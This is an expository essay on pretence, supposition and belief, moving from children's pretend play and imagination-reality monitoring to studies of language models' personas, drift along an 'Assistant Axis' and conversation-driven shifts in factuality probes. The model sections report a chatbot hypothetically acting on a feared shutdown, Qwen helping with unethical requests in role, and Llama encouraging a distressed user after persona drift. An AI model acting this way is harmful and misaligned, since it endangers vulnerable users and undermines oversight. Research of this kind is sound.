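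Some results with simpler questions support this reply. In a 1996 study by Custer, three-year-olds heard about characters such as a boy who had hooked an old boot and was pretending it was a fish. They were fairly good at choosing the picture that showed what the character was thinking. Friedman and Leslie also reject a compromise in which young children recognise only an intention to behave as if something were so, arguing that it has many of the same problems as the purely behavioural theory.

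Lillard's experiments test how children judge someone else's pretending, not whether they can pretend themselves. Children who misjudge Moe have been pretending for two years or more without coming to believe that bananas are telephones. Whichever theory of their concepts is right, they can keep pretence separate from belief well before they can explain what makes something a pretence.

### Changed beliefs or only changed feelings

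Gendler's *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003) pairs quarantining with a second normal feature of children's games, *mirroring*, in which pretend events follow the pattern of real ones. Quarantining usually works well. None of the students who acted out restaurant scenes for Nichols and Stich said they had ever felt they were really in a restaurant. But Nichols and Stich also quote a recorded conversation in which a four-year-old called Abe refuses to pretend that a monster is coming, because "it's too scary". Abe may know that no monster will come and still expect to be frightened, in which case his refusal would be an example of contagion.

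The psychologist Paul Harris and colleagues (1991) found that imagining a creature affected how children behaved. They showed four- and six-year-olds two boxes that the children agreed were empty, then asked them to imagine a creature inside one, such as a rabbit or a monster. When the experimenter left the room, the children were more likely to go up to that box than to the other, and many touched or opened it. Some of the younger children who had imagined a monster did not want the experimenter to leave. Afterwards, a number of children admitted they had wondered whether something was inside.

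Adults react to labels in a similar way. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues (1986), participants watched someone pour sugar from one packet into two bottles, then labelled one bottle "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were less willing to drink sugar water made from the bottle labelled "sodium cyanide", although they had seen that both held the same sugar. In a 1990 follow-up, even the label "not sodium cyanide" made people reluctant to drink. The word "not" should have removed the worry, much as "suppose" should keep a listener from taking what follows as a claim.

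The participants in Rozin's experiment had probably not changed their beliefs. Someone who thought a bottle contained cyanide would warn the others in the room, whereas someone who felt uneasy about the label would just pick the other cup. Gendler later introduced the term *alief* for an automatic state that combines a thought, a feeling and an urge to act, and can conflict with the person's beliefs. The term describes these cases well, but it does not explain why a thought sometimes has these effects and sometimes doesn't.

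The children with the boxes are harder to classify. Those who said they had wondered about the creature may have come to think there was a slight chance one was there. Opening the box took almost no effort, so even a small doubt would have been reason enough to look. In Woolley and Phelps (1994), a mistake had greater consequences. Children imagined an object in an empty box, and when an adult came in who needed that object, the children rarely handed over the box. This suggests that imagining something makes children curious or uneasy more easily than it changes what they will rely on.

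Researchers may also attribute effects to imagination that come from the senses. Velleman borrowed David Hume's example of a man hanging high above the ground in a secure metal cage. The man trembles and grips the bars although he knows he is safe. Velleman thinks he grips them because he imagines falling, while Van Leeuwen thinks the grip is a reflex triggered by the sight of the ground far below. To show that imagining is the cause, an experimenter has to keep what people see the same and change only what they imagine, as Harris and colleagues did.

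### Language models as role players

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A language model's training text includes an enormous range of speakers. Given a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the model continues the assistant's lines. On this view, saying that the chatbot "knows" or "wants" something is like saying it of a character in a play.

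The comparison with an actor is inexact. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person playing honestly would have picked one object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues therefore suggest that a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues.

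They also warn that playing a role can have real effects. A chatbot that can send emails or spend money might play a character who fears being shut down, and any emails it sent in that role would be as real as those from someone who was actually afraid. Similarly, when the driver plays with her son, she really moves her hand to block the toy cars, but she knows which cars are toys.

One objection to the role-play account is that pretending requires a state in which one is not pretending. An actor playing Hamlet still knows where the theatre's exits are, and he stops playing Hamlet when the performance ends. If a language model only ever plays characters, calling its behaviour pretence seems to add nothing to the claim that it produces text. Van Leeuwen's regress argument is about people, but it makes the objection more precise. Something in the model would have to represent that it is playing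 a role, and that representation could not itself be part of a role.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that some models have a default character to return to. The researchers studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they wrote five prompts and had the models answer 240 questions under each prompt. They then averaged the models' activations for each role and for their ordinary answers. The roles differed most along one dimension, with bards, ghosts and tricksters near one end and analysts and reviewers near the other. The models' default character, the helpful Assistant that developers train them to be, was almost at the reviewers' end. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to this default the *Assistant Axis*.

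Researchers changed Qwen's activations along an axis that runs toward or away from its Assistant persona. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Moving a model along the axis changes whether it presents itself as the character or as a model helping with the job, so the axis reflects more than the style of an answer.

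In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's activations moved far from the default. They moved back as the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, even though nobody had told Qwen to stop playing the broker. By then Qwen refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

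This answers part of the objection, because the models do have a state that they tend to return to. Whether they are pretending in that state is less clear. Lu and colleagues call the Assistant a character. When they pushed models without assistant training towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more like therapists and consultants, which suggests that developers built the default partly from human types in the training text. If belief is a matter of function, that origin would not matter. A default character can provide a model's actual picture of the world if the model relies on it whenever no role applies. The experiment by Smith and colleagues described earlier supports treating the default character differently from adopted roles, since Gemini gave up its dramatic roles easily but held on to the false statement that it was Qwen.

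A default is still not enough for pretence, because a pretender also has to keep track of the fact that she is playing. The Assistant Axis measures how much a model resembles its usual self, not whether it represents that it is playing. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Qwen may therefore have returned to its default because the questions became ordinary, without representing that a game had ended.

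Models also left the default when nobody had asked them to play a role. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama's reply encouraged them. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while keeping Llama's activations from falling below a typical level on the axis, its reply recognised the signs of serious distress. Van Leeuwen could stop pretending when Chris said he was really stuck, because he had known all along that it was a game. Llama was not playing a game, so its drift looks more like a change in its default than like pretending. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length, and other AI systems played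 most of the users, so it is unclear how often such drift happens in products people use.

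## How brains tell the imagined from the perceived

Someone who starts a game of pretend knows she is pretending because she chose to play. Mental images can come to mind without such a choice, and the brain seems to produce them with much of the machinery it uses for seeing. If the brain doesn't mark an image as imagined, as quotation marks or a scope tag would, it has to infer from other signs whether the image came from the eyes.

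### Why imagining borrows from seeing

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea start from the purpose of imagining in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (2026). A shopper, for example, might wonder whether a couch will fit through her front door. She pictures it tilted, then standing on end, and realises that one arm would catch the frame. Her imagining is useful only if it draws on what she has learned from seeing and moving furniture. She must also still know that the couch is in the shop.

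A brain could keep a complete second perceptual system just for imagining, so that nothing imagined could pass for perception. But the second system would need everything the first had learned, which Dijkstra and colleagues consider a very inefficient use of neural resources. Copying only the images needed into a separate workspace would use fewer resources, but a copied image alone isn't enough to predict what happens next. Dijkstra and colleagues compare it to a photograph of a video game. The photograph records the state of play, but the camera doesn't contain the program needed to continue the game.

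The remaining option is to run the imagined scene through the perceptual system, using the connections it has learned. Brain scans and recordings from single neurons suggest human brains do this. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses recordings by Wadia and colleagues in which seeing and imagining shared 40% of neurons in part of the visual system. Fleming and Dijkstra think the true overlap is probably larger, because such measurements are noisy.

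When imagining reuses the system for seeing, activity in that system could mean either that the couch is in the hall or that the shopper is picturing it there. The other two arrangements avoid this problem. Nichols and Stich's model also uses one inference mechanism for beliefs and suppositions, but it keeps their contents in separate boxes. If seeing and imagining use the same neurons, there may be no similar separation between what is seen and what is imagined.

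### Cues in place of a label

Psychologists had already studied a similar problem in memory. Marcia Johnson and colleagues proposed the *source-monitoring framework*, which Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023) summarise in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*. On this account, people have to infer where a memory came from because the memory has no label giving its source. They use cues such as how much sensory detail it contains, what context comes with it, and whether it includes traces of mental effort. The driver probably saw the lowered barrier if she remembers rain dripping off it, but was probably planning if she remembers adding up ferry times.

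Gilbert's two libraries both tag at least some of their books. Johnson's library has no tags, so the librarian has to judge from the text whether a book is fiction. She will sometimes mistake a detailed novel for history, or a dull history for fiction. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* reports an error that fits this account. After participants imagined an event, their confidence that it had happened to them rose more than it did for events they had not imagined. This could be carry-over through memory, or imagining an event may just make it feel more familiar.

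Dijkstra and colleagues consider similar cues for telling imagination from perception in the moment, including the amount of detail. Imagining tends to leave things out, as when someone imagines the taste of tea-flavoured jelly but not the plate, so rich detail is some evidence of perception. It would be proof only if people imagined nothing but rough spatial outlines, and they can imagine more than that. A shopper working out whether a couch will fit through the door may also picture its colour, which doesn't affect the fit. Other tasks require detail. After food poisoning, someone may need to recall exactly how the dish looked and tasted, so that she can avoid similar dishes without giving up a whole category of food.

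Control is another possible cue, because imagining usually takes deliberate effort. But some mental images appear involuntarily, and people also control what they see when they direct their attention, as when searching a crowd for a red coat. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain must weigh several cues and adjust to the task. They suggest that circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, may do this.

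The evidence that any particular brain region distinguishes the imagined from the perceived is weak. Lavallé and colleagues combined nine brain-imaging studies, with a total of 172 participants, in which people judged whether they had perceived or imagined something earlier. Few regions remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With a more lenient threshold, they identified part of the cerebellum and a part of the prefrontal cortex that earlier researchers had emphasised.

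*Imagery*, an article on how mental images interfere with perception, contrasts two philosophers' views of vividness. David Hume held that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary. Thomas Reid thought it nonsense that sensation, memory, belief and imagination should differ only in liveliness. Vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects. *Imagery* therefore uses "strength" for a combination of vividness, plausibility, controllability and anything else that helps distinguish images from reality.

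### Perky's hidden projector

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain place on a wall. One of the objects was a red tomato, according to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* Without telling the participants, she projected faint pictures of the same objects onto the same place. None noticed that the pictures were real. Psychologists call this result the *Perky effect*, and it suggests that people use their intentions as a cue to whether they are imagining something. The participants had meant to picture a tomato, so when one appeared, they thought they had imagined it.

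Later researchers did not always get the same result. Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined?* (2023) reports that some gave each participant many trials, which made the results less clear. Once people suspect that real pictures may appear, they start looking for them.

*Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) avoided this by testing each person only once. Participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined stripes tilted left or right, and rated how vivid their image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise without warning, either at the imagined tilt or at right angles to it. After giving the usual rating, participants said whether the screen had shown stripes or only noise.

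Dijkstra and Fleming compared three accounts of how imagined and real signals might interact. Suppose someone's mental image of stripes has a strength of 2, the real stripes have a strength of 1, and she calls stripes real if their apparent strength exceeds 2.5. The table shows the result under a simplified version of each account when the imagined and real stripes have the same tilt.

| Account | Apparent strength of the real stripes | Effect of imagining the same tilt |
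|---|---|---|
| Imagination and perception are separate | 1 | None |
| Imagination explains away what the eyes detect (Perky) | 1 − 2 = −1 | Real stripes are harder to notice |
| The two signals add together | 1 + 2 = 3 | Real stripes are more likely to seem real |

The total exceeds 2.5 only if the signals add together. When the tilts differ, the signals support different stripes, so they don't add. The full models also include random variation, so they predict how often people will call the stripes real.

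Dijkstra and Fleming recruited 400 people and analyzed data from 272. They excluded most of the others for failing to reliably tell the two tilts apart at that faintness, or for reporting the wrong one. When the tilts matched, 41% of participants called the stripes real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. In the matching group, people who called the stripes real also rated their own image as more vivid, averaging 3.12 against 2.16 for those who did not. Both results fit the account in which the signals add.

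Participants might have rated the real stripes by mistake when asked about their mental image. To rule this out, Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with no stripes on the screen. They kept recruiting until 40 usable participants had reported stripes that were not there, which gave a sample of 339. Those who reported stripes had again rated their last image as more vivid than those who did not (2.80 against 2.29).

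Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that people compare the combined signal with a *reality threshold*. Imagining is usually too weak to reach it, so people seldom confuse imagining with perceiving in daily life. Their model gives everyone the same fixed threshold, which should make people with vivid imagery more inclined to say "real", but ratings from the earlier trials suggest that this is too simple. When the tilts matched, people who called the stripes real had given their previous images an average of 2.11, and their ratings rose by about one point on the last trial. People who called the stripes imaginary had started higher, at 2.48, and their ratings fell slightly. Those who said "real" may have noticed that the last image was stronger than their images usually were. In the second experiment, by contrast, people who reported stripes had rated their images as more vivid from the start.

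A threshold that changes with circumstances could also explain Perky's result. Few people in 1910 would have expected a hidden projector, so her participants may have needed stronger evidence before they judged a picture to be real. Dijkstra and Fleming also consider that her result may have been a false positive from a small sample.

### A signal in visual cortex

Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues scanned people's brains during a similar task to look for the combined signal (*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, 2025). The 26 participants (according to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*) looked for faint stripes while imagining stripes at the same tilt or at right angles to them. Real stripes were present half the time.

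The fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, helps people recognise objects and faces. Its activity increased with the combined strength of what participants saw and imagined, and fluctuations in that activity from trial to trial predicted when they would confuse the two. The region also interacted with a network at the front of the brain that reflected their yes-or-no answers. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers think the anterior insula compares the fusiform signal with a threshold.

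These are correlations, so they don't show that fusiform activity makes something seem real. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her team plans to stimulate the region to test whether it does. Stripes in noise are also much simpler than anything people usually need to judge as real or imagined. Dijkstra expects that someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant still won't think it's real, because pink elephants don't exist. Her team is now studying how context affects these judgments.

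The brain may also have information besides the strength of a signal to tell the imagined from the perceived. Wadia and colleagues trained a program to distinguish perceived objects from imagined ones using only a few neurons in the visual system. Those neurons therefore carry information about the difference, but Fleming and Dijkstra note that nobody knows what information the program used. The program's success also doesn't show that the brain uses the same information, which it would have to do for the difference to serve as a status mark.

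### Seeming real and being judged real

In a lucid dream, a train can look as lifelike as a real one even though the dreamer knows she is dreaming. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some of their sight, generally know that what they see isn't there. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) uses these cases to separate how real an experience seems from what the person believes about it.

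Perky's participants may have been in a similar condition, except that the pictures they saw were real. Their reports included the remark "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". The pictures seemed real to the participants, but they judged them to be imaginary because they knew of no other explanation.

Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming tested whether people can tell that imagining has influenced what they see. In their first experiment, 102 participants looked for faint stripes over many trials while imagining the same stripes, stripes at right angles to them, or nothing. They reported stripes more readily when imagining the same ones. Someone who realised that imagining had this effect should be less confident in her "yes" answers on those trials and more confident in her "no" answers.

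Confidence instead seemed to shift with the error. In a statistical model of the ratings, the amount of evidence people needed to feel confident shifted along with the amount they needed to say "yes". More standard tests gave less clear results, with no significant change in confidence in the first experiment. In a repeat with 111 people, however, participants were more confident in their "yes" answers when they had been imagining the same stripes.

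Yet many participants recognised the influence when asked afterwards. Of the 51 who answered the question after the first experiment, 24 thought imagining had affected whether they saw stripes, and 8 thought it had not. In the repeat, participants generally said that imagining the same stripes had made them more likely to report seeing some. How strongly they believed this did not correlate detectably with how much imagining had actually affected them. People can therefore know that their imagination misleads them and still fail to correct for it when making a judgement.

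Telling imagination from perception is not enough to separate supposition from belief. The driver may picture the same lowered barrier whether she believes the bridge is closed or only supposes it, and even a perfect reality-monitoring mechanism would classify both images as imagined. If she supposes it without picturing anything, the mechanism has nothing to classify. Reality monitoring can still prevent one kind of carry-over, in which she mistakes her own image for something she saw and comes to believe what it shows.

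### Whether monitoring makes perception conscious

Some researchers think reality monitoring is part of what makes perception conscious. They start from *higher-order theories*, which hold that a perception becomes conscious when another state in the same mind represents or evaluates it. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters describe how these researchers disagree about what the evaluation uses. Hakwan Lau proposes a dedicated signal for reality monitoring, while Stephen Fleming's framework relies mainly on how vivid the perception is. When the scanning study appeared, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) described the fusiform signals as something that higher brain regions monitor.

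*The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) develops a related idea from a machine-learning method called the *generative adversarial network*. One part, the generator, produces fake data, such as images. Another, the discriminator, receives real and fake examples and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training makes the discriminator's estimates more accurate and makes the generator produce fakes that the discriminator is more likely to rate as real. Gershman suggests that the visual system works like a generator, that an area at the front of the brain works like a discriminator, and that people consciously perceive what the discriminator classifies as real.

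He uses the example of bathroom wallpaper. The eyes pick up little detail at the edges of vision, but the wallpaper there looks as detailed as it does straight ahead. People are also sure that it continues behind their heads, yet they don't seem to see it there. How real something looks therefore differs from how strongly someone believes in it. On Gershman's account, the generator produces convincing detail for the edges of vision but nothing that would pass for seeing behind one's head.

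This account has a difficulty, because training that makes imagination more lifelike also makes it harder to tell from perception. If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated examples, and a pattern is three times as common among the real ones, the best possible discriminator gives that pattern a probability of 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of being real. If the generator becomes so good that every pattern is equally common in both groups, that probability is always 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. A perfectly trained brain would therefore need some other cue, such as a record of its own effort. Gershman calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative".

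The wider proposal also has to explain why people are conscious of things they know they are imagining. Dijkstra and Fleming's participants rated the vividness of images that most of them correctly judged to be imaginary. If only signals judged real become conscious, they should have had no images to rate. A defender can reply that the monitor first separates meaningful signals from random neural noise and then separates perception from imagination, so that either kind of signal could be conscious. This is plausible, but it means that judging something real is no longer what makes it conscious.

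Lucid dreams and Charles Bonnet syndrome create a similar problem, because people have vivid experiences they know are unreal. Supporters therefore have to assume a monitor that works automatically and whose output can differ from what the person believes. The experiments with stripes are compatible with such a monitor, but they don't show that consciousness depends on it. They measured whether people thought the stripes were on the screen, and a brain could sort imagined signals from perceived ones even if the sorting didn't make anything conscious.

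### What a similar mechanism would mean for an AI system

A household robot might use one neural network both to interpret its camera images and to imagine what would happen if it moved a chair. It would face the same problem as the shopper with her couch, and a monitor could stop it from steering around a chair it had only imagined in the doorway. An engineer could often solve this more simply by having the robot record which images came from the camera. Inferring the source from cues would help if that record were missing, for example when the robot retrieved an old image from memory.

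Such a monitor would be weak evidence that the robot was conscious. If sorting real images from generated ones were enough, a program that screens photographs for fakes would be conscious, which few people would accept. Supporters of the proposal could add that the system must monitor its own perceptual states and that the results must influence what it believes and does. The robot might meet both conditions. Whether it was conscious would then depend on whether the theory is true, and looking inside the robot could not establish that.

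The monitor would also not determine which claims the robot should believe. If its owner says "suppose the kitchen is on fire", the words reach its microphone, and a monitor that checks where signals come from should classify them as perceived. The robot could classify them correctly and still mistakenly call the fire brigade. Conversely, if the robot works out from a floor plan that the kitchen has no second exit, it should rely on that conclusion in a real fire, even though it produced the conclusion internally. Similarly, a language model could know which words came from the user and which it wrote itself without knowing which of them to treat as true.

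## How language models handle a hypothetical in their prompt

When a user types "suppose the bridge is closed" and asks for a travel plan, a language model has to combine the closure with what it learned in training about bridges and ferries, and set aside whatever conflicts with it. The model could plan a trip across the bridge anyway (intrusion), or still treat the bridge as closed when the user later asks about the real one (carry-over). Researchers have looked for these errors in models' answers and have used probes to look for their causes in the models' activations.

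### When the premise contradicts what the model learned

If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer, a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. Researchers call this a *multi-hop* question because the answer takes more than one fact. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives this example and tests models on similar questions about causes.

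In each question, Yamin and colleagues told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event causes a further one. The answer was yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in its thinking mode. They also tested GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step, and again after fine-tuning it on 160 worked examples.

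| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50%; slightly higher after fine-tuning |
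| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High; nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

When the premise contradicted stored knowledge, the answers switched between the premise and the stored fact. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor using GPT-5 solved the problem.

The wording of the prompts may make models look worse at supposing than they are. After "assume", the prompts ask whether rain *does* cause cacti to grow rather than whether it *would*. The version that asks for a direct answer also tells the model to feel free to extrapolate beyond the context, which a model could take as permission to answer about the real world. The desert premise is also hard to apply, and even a careful person might hesitate, because it leaves open what else rain would do in a world where it spreads deserts.

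Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's answers when the premise was irrelevant, but worsened those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on an invented set of linked facts until the networks could combine two facts they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned the networks on equal numbers of three kinds of counterfactual question. The table gives real-world equivalents.

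| Question | Right answer | Answer from repeating the country in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain (wrong) |
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy (right) |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada (wrong) |

Early in fine-tuning, the networks learned to repeat whatever the premise ended with, which works only for questions like the second. They never did well on questions like the third, even though one in three of their training examples was of that type. They could use a premise but did not learn when to ignore it. Fine-tuning itself did not cause this failure, because networks that learned to write out their intermediate steps, with no counterfactual premise, reached 100%.

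The networks did much better when their training included counterfactual questions from the start. Accuracy then approached 100% even on the hardest kind of question, and it rose faster when a special symbol marked the counterfactual examples. The networks learned how to treat this status mark while they learned the facts. They also succeeded without it, perhaps because the layout of counterfactual questions already sets them apart.

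GPT-4o and GPT-5 mostly had trouble overriding their stored knowledge, whereas the fine-tuned networks relied too much on the premise. Yamin and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because developers train commercial models to give factual answers. That is plausible, but they did not compare a commercial model with and without such training.

The contradiction seems to cause more trouble than the counterfactual reasoning. Miller and colleagues trained their small networks on problems like the gardener's fertiliser calculation. In each problem, the network receives a series of number pairs that follow a hidden rule and must predict what the second number in one pair would have been if the first had been different. With enough pairs, a transformer's predictions were close to the best possible. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that lets it copy information from earlier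 in its context, did not improve with more pairs. Older types of network that don't use attention also learned the task, though less accurately than the full transformer.

The rule changed from problem to problem, so these networks had no stored fact about a particular problem that the premise could contradict. They were also trained only on this kind of problem. Their success shows that a transformer can learn to keep the actual circumstances fixed while changing one value, but not that a commercial model does so when a user says "suppose".

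It is unclear whether the weakness that Yamin and colleagues found persists in 2026 models. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) still treats failure on counterfactual questions as the clearest illustration of language models' trouble with causal reasoning. But that is a general claim, and models have changed a good deal since GPT-5, so answering the question would require newer models' scores on the same task. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models answer "what if" questions at length, and a language model then breaks each answer into single claims and the relations between them. This could reveal the step at which a model wrongly brings in a real-world fact, which a yes-or-no answer can't show.

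Premises can also change what a model says about the actual world. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether ordinary true statements, such as that Surat is in India, were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after giving each model a list of 100 statements to treat as true. Some lists came from fiction, with statements such as that the cartoon city Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific. Others were about invented places, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. A model *retracted* a statement if it stopped calling it true after reading the list. Lists about invented places generally caused more retractions than lists from fiction, and models often retracted over half the statements they had accepted.

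Familiar fiction may disrupt a model's answers less because Bikini Bottom appears in its training data as part of a cartoon, while Norminsk has no such context. But these retractions are not clear cases of carry-over. A model can stop calling Surat's location true without accepting that Norminsk exists. It may have answered "neither" because a page of strange names made that seem the expected reply.

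We also can't tell from answers alone whether a model that follows a premise believes it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) studied false facts about a model's own situation, but measured only whether the model acted on them. The researchers made no claim about belief because the model might merely have gone along with what it was told. Other researchers have tried to distinguish belief from compliance by examining activations.

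### Judging an event impossible

One might expect a model that handles hypotheticals well to distinguish what could happen from what could not. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in language models' activations. They used sentences from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) that differ only in their endings. For example, "chill a drink using" can be followed by "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense). Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that people readily separated impossible phrases from inconceivable ones when asked to sort them, although they rated both as having almost no chance of happening.

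To find how a model represents the difference between probable and impossible events, Lepori and colleagues recorded its activations at the full stop of paired sentences, one describing a probable event and the other an impossible version. They subtracted the activations for the impossible version from those for the probable one and averaged the differences over many pairs. They call the resulting direction in activation space a *modal difference vector*.

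Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The average difference is the vector (3, −1). A sentence about washing one's hair with shampoo gives activations of (3, 2), and one about washing it with a rainbow gives (1, 3). The method multiplies each activation by the matching number in the vector and adds the results, which gives 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7 for the shampoo sentence and 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0 for the rainbow sentence. The shampoo sentence scores higher, so the method classifies its event as the probable one.

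In models with at least two billion weights, this method matched or beat a simpler one that picks the sentence with the lower probability under the model as the one describing the less possible event. It also worked on sentences from other experiments, including pairs with the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. During training, the vectors separated inconceivable events from the rest first and improbable events from impossible ones last, a distinction young children also find hard.

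The vectors also helped to predict people's judgements. When people were asked whether someone could clean a cloud, 5% thought so. A formula using the vectors from Google's Gemma 2 9B predicted 9%, while one using the probability of the sentence predicted 57%. People were almost evenly divided on whether someone could stay awake for five days, and the formula using the vectors predicted 67%. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that changing activations along the vectors changes what a model writes, so the model may use the information in them.

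Judging an event impossible is different from supposing it. A bridge closure is a probable event whether the driver believes in it, supposes it or denies it. A mathematician can suppose that there are finitely many primes, which is impossible, and a lottery winner believes something very improbable. Modal difference vectors classify what a sentence describes, while a status mark has to determine how the system uses the sentence. These experiments also presented each sentence alone, without asking the model to suppose it. To reason well under a supposition, a model might need to set aside its judgement that an event is impossible. If a story is set where fire cools things, a strong signal that this is impossible could cause the model's real-world beliefs to intrude on its reasoning about the story.

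### A factuality probe before and after a conversation

A better candidate for a status mark would change when a model treats the same content differently. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported changes of this kind in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026). They trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, then applied it at different points in a conversation.

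The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions on general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and on basic facts about the model. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. The probe learned to give factual answers higher scores. Because the researchers supplied both answers, they could see how the model represented an answer it would not have given.

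To summarise the results, the researchers calculated a *margin*. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences. Suppose the question is whether the model has subjective experiences, and the researchers count "no" as factual. If "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores −3, the question adds 2 − (−3) = 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it adds −1 − 2 = −3. A negative total means the probe rates the non-factual answers as more factual overall.

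Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed a simple check. They told Gemma that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and they included two examples. The margin for general facts turned negative. Three short exchanges presumably hadn't changed Gemma's beliefs about basic science, so the probe had probably learned to detect the right answer to give, which in ordinary conversations is also the factual answer. They therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both cases.

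They then tested the new probe on two conversations that Gemma had not written, replaying each as though Gemma had given the replies. In one, from earlier published research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

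The accuracy of Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

The change was therefore selective, although in the chakra conversation it also affected answers about what the model was, perhaps because the replies there included claims to be a god.

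Several variations help explain the change. The probe gave much the same result when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as similar as they could, so it did not matter that another model had written the original replies. They also replayed an argument between two language models over whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched between the roles.

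Another test added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user told the model that it had been under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticised them. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the factual answers but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

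Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The margin hardly changed after the model had written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that shared the tested model's name and became conscious. We would expect this if a clear sign of fiction works as a status mark. But the earlier replies in the conversations made claims in the first person, while in the stories the model only told the user about characters. Either the fictional label or the change of speaker could have protected the model's representation of the facts.

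The shift was somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B than in the 27B version, and the 4B version changed little, possibly because it was worse at following a long context. Lampinen and colleagues could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, where the margin also reversed. That model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a shift.

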